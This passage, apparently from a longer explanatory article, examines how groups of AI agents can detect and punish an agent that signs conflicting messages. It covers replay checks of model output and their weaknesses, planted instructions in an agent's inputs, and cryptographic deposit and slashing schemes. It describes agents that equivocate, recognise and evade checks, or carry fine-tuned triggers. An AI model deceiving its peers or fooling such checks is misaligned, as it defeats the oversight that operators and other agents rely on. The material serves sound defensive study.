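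The check works only if the model gives nearly the same output each time. Zhou tested nine models at a sampling temperature of 0, which makes a model choose the most probable next word, and measured the share of character positions at which each pair of outputs matched. Repeated answers from Claude Haiku 4.5 matched at 98.7% of positions on average, those from GPT-4.1 at 61.7%, and those from Kimi K2.5 at 16.9%. Answers from different models averaged 11.4%. The best single threshold for telling same-model pairs from different-model pairs was 14.6%, so honest replays of Kimi K2.5 must often fail the test.

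Replay was good at detecting substituted models. Zhou fine-tuned three small open models to misbehave when they encountered certain triggers. Replay caught at least 90% of the altered models in every configuration, because the fine-tuning had also changed their ordinary answers. If a model passes n randomly chosen checks, then with 99% confidence it would differ detectably from the declared model on at most 1 − 0.01^(1/n) of similar inputs, or 4.5% for 100 checks. An agent could still deviate on the one task that matters, particularly if it can recognize the checks.

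The character measure is also a poor test of whether two answers mean the same thing. "Supplier X passed the check." and "Supplier X failed the check." match at 25 of 28 positions, or 89%. This pair would have passed even the 85% threshold Zhou used in one test of a complete agent system, while an honest paraphrase would fail. An investigator should compare verdict fields instead.

Replaying the input through A's model can help test whether a restart caused the conflicting answers, but how much it helps depends on how consistent the model is. If the model almost always gives the same answer to the same input, two opposite answers are suspicious. If its answers often change, an accident is plausible, and a replay that produces both verdicts supports that explanation. But the replay can't rule out deliberate equivocation, because A could have queried its model repeatedly until it had one answer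 for B and another for D.

### The key, the model, the operator and the outsider

Zhou observes that a signature shows who sent a message but not what computation produced it. Investigators have to consider four possibilities separately for A's two messages.

| Question | Do the two signatures answer it? | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Did someone use A's key for both messages? | Yes | None needed |
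| Did A's model write both texts? | No | Independent records of model calls, replay checks |
| Did the operator order the conflict or cause it through carelessness? | No | A's instructions, restart logs, the stored messages |
| Did an outsider plant instructions in text that A read? | No | The complete inputs, with their senders' signatures |

Even finding out what the operator did can take much longer than verifying the proof. SSV Network's *Slashing Post Mortem September 2025* (2025) describes how one Ethereum validator lost money for signing two conflicting votes. SSV's staff confirmed the alert within nine minutes, but then spent about three hours collecting logs from six operators. They traced the conflict to a key-management error outside SSV's system.

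Replay does not settle who is to blame when someone has planted instructions in an agent's input. If a supplier's file contains instructions for A to report different results to B and D, the honest model will probably follow them too when an investigator reruns it on that file, so the replay will match and A will seem to have behaved normally. In Zhou's tests with such attacks, the records helped investigators find where the planted text had entered, but only after the attack.

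Laws and colleagues count an agent under an attacker's control as malicious. That makes sense for deciding whether to keep accepting its messages, since a compromised A is as dangerous to B and D as a dishonest one. It is less obviously fair to punish A's operator on the same basis. A rival could even plant instructions to make A sign conflicting messages and lose its place in the group.

There is still a good argument for holding the operator responsible for equivocation. An operator cannot guarantee that a language model's answer is true or that the model will resist every planted instruction, but it can put a few lines of ordinary code between the model and the signing key to block a second text for the same slot. Neither a restart nor a planted instruction can then produce two signed versions. The main exception is a stolen key, which an attacker can use without going through the code.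 An operator can reduce that risk by keeping the key in a separate device, and should report a theft as soon as it discovers one.

### Exclusion and reputation

Once B and D hold a proof of equivocation, they can immediately stop accepting messages signed with A's key, whatever the cause. If A's operator later shows that A restarted and that the software has been fixed, the group can readmit A under a new key. The group should wait for the operator's explanation before imposing a penalty it cannot reverse.

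Reputation scores are better suited to weaker evidence, such as blamed pairs, because a few accidents do little damage to an agent with a long record. But *Liar, Liar, Coins on Fire!* (Ruffing, Kate and Schröder, 2015) notes that a sender loses reputation only after the recipients are harmed, and that anonymous or pseudonymous senders often escape any penalty. If A can rejoin for free under a new name and key, it can escape its bad reputation.

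### Deposits that equivocation unlocks

Ruffing and colleagues therefore have the sender put money at stake in advance, using the cryptocurrency Bitcoin:

1. A locks a deposit until a set date. Before then, a payment from it needs both A's secret key and the key of a *beneficiary* chosen in advance. After that date, A can withdraw the money alone.
2. With every statement, A sends a short piece of data that ties the statement to its slot. Recipients refuse statements without valid data.
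3. If A makes two different statements for one slot, anyone who holds both can calculate A's secret key.
4. The recipients send the key to the beneficiary, who uses it to take the deposit.

The third step relies on a special kind of hash. Let α be A's secret key, x the statement converted to a number, and r a number that A sends with it. Each slot has a fixed value c, and A must choose r so that

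x + αr = c,

where all calculations are modulo a large prime number. Only someone who knows α can find a suitable r for a new statement. Recipients never see c itself, but they can check the equation using a disguised form of c and A's public key. One statement gives them one equation with two unknowns, c and α, so the key remains secret. A second statement for the same slot gives another equation, and together they reveal the key:

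α = (x₁ − x₂) / (r₂ − r₁).

Suppose α = 3 and c = 10. If "passed" corresponds to x = 4, A must send r = 2, because 4 + 3 × 2 = 10. If "failed" corresponds to x = 7, A must send r = 1, because 7 + 3 × 1 = 10. A recipient who has both pairs of values can calculate α = (4 − 7) / (1 − 2) = 3. The full scheme arranges the slots in a very large tree, so A can use one public key for all of them.

The scheme needs no judge to decide that A equivocated, so there is also no judge to consider an excuse. It treats any difference in wording as a different statement, so an honest agent that restarts and paraphrases its verdict would reveal its key just as a dishonest one would. The software of Ruffing and colleagues keeps a list of the slots A has used and refuses to use one twice, but this helps only if the list survives the restart. A should also sign its ordinary messages with a different key, since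 anyone who extracts the deposit key could otherwise sign them in A's name.

The deposit must be larger than what A could gain by cheating. If equivocating would earn A $20,000 and the recipients have a 50% chance of comparing their messages before the deposit unlocks, the deposit must exceed $40,000. If they discover the conflict after A has withdrawn the deposit, A loses nothing. The penalty also fails if the beneficiary is A's accomplice. A second version of the scheme names no beneficiary in advance. Once the lock expires, the money goes to whoever adds the next block of transactions to the Bitcoin blockchain.

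Deposits make new identities more expensive only if the group requires one for every key. A could still join under two names, send one version under each and withdraw both deposits later, because neither key would have made two statements for the same slot. To prevent this, the group has to tie each key to a known company or person, which would also give the group someone to hold responsible in court.

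A court may also be necessary when the offenders control the penalty system. On blockchains such as Ethereum, a penalty takes effect only when the validators include it in the shared record. Chung and Liu-Zhang (2026) prove in *Too Late to Slash* that automatic forfeiture does not deter a coalition large enough to keep its own penalties out of that record, however large the deposits are. Their model leaves out the fall in the currency's value that such an attack might cause, which could deter some participants. A small group of agents that votes on its own penalties is more vulnerable, because a few dishonest members may be enough to block a penalty. Having someone outside the group hold the deposits would be safer.
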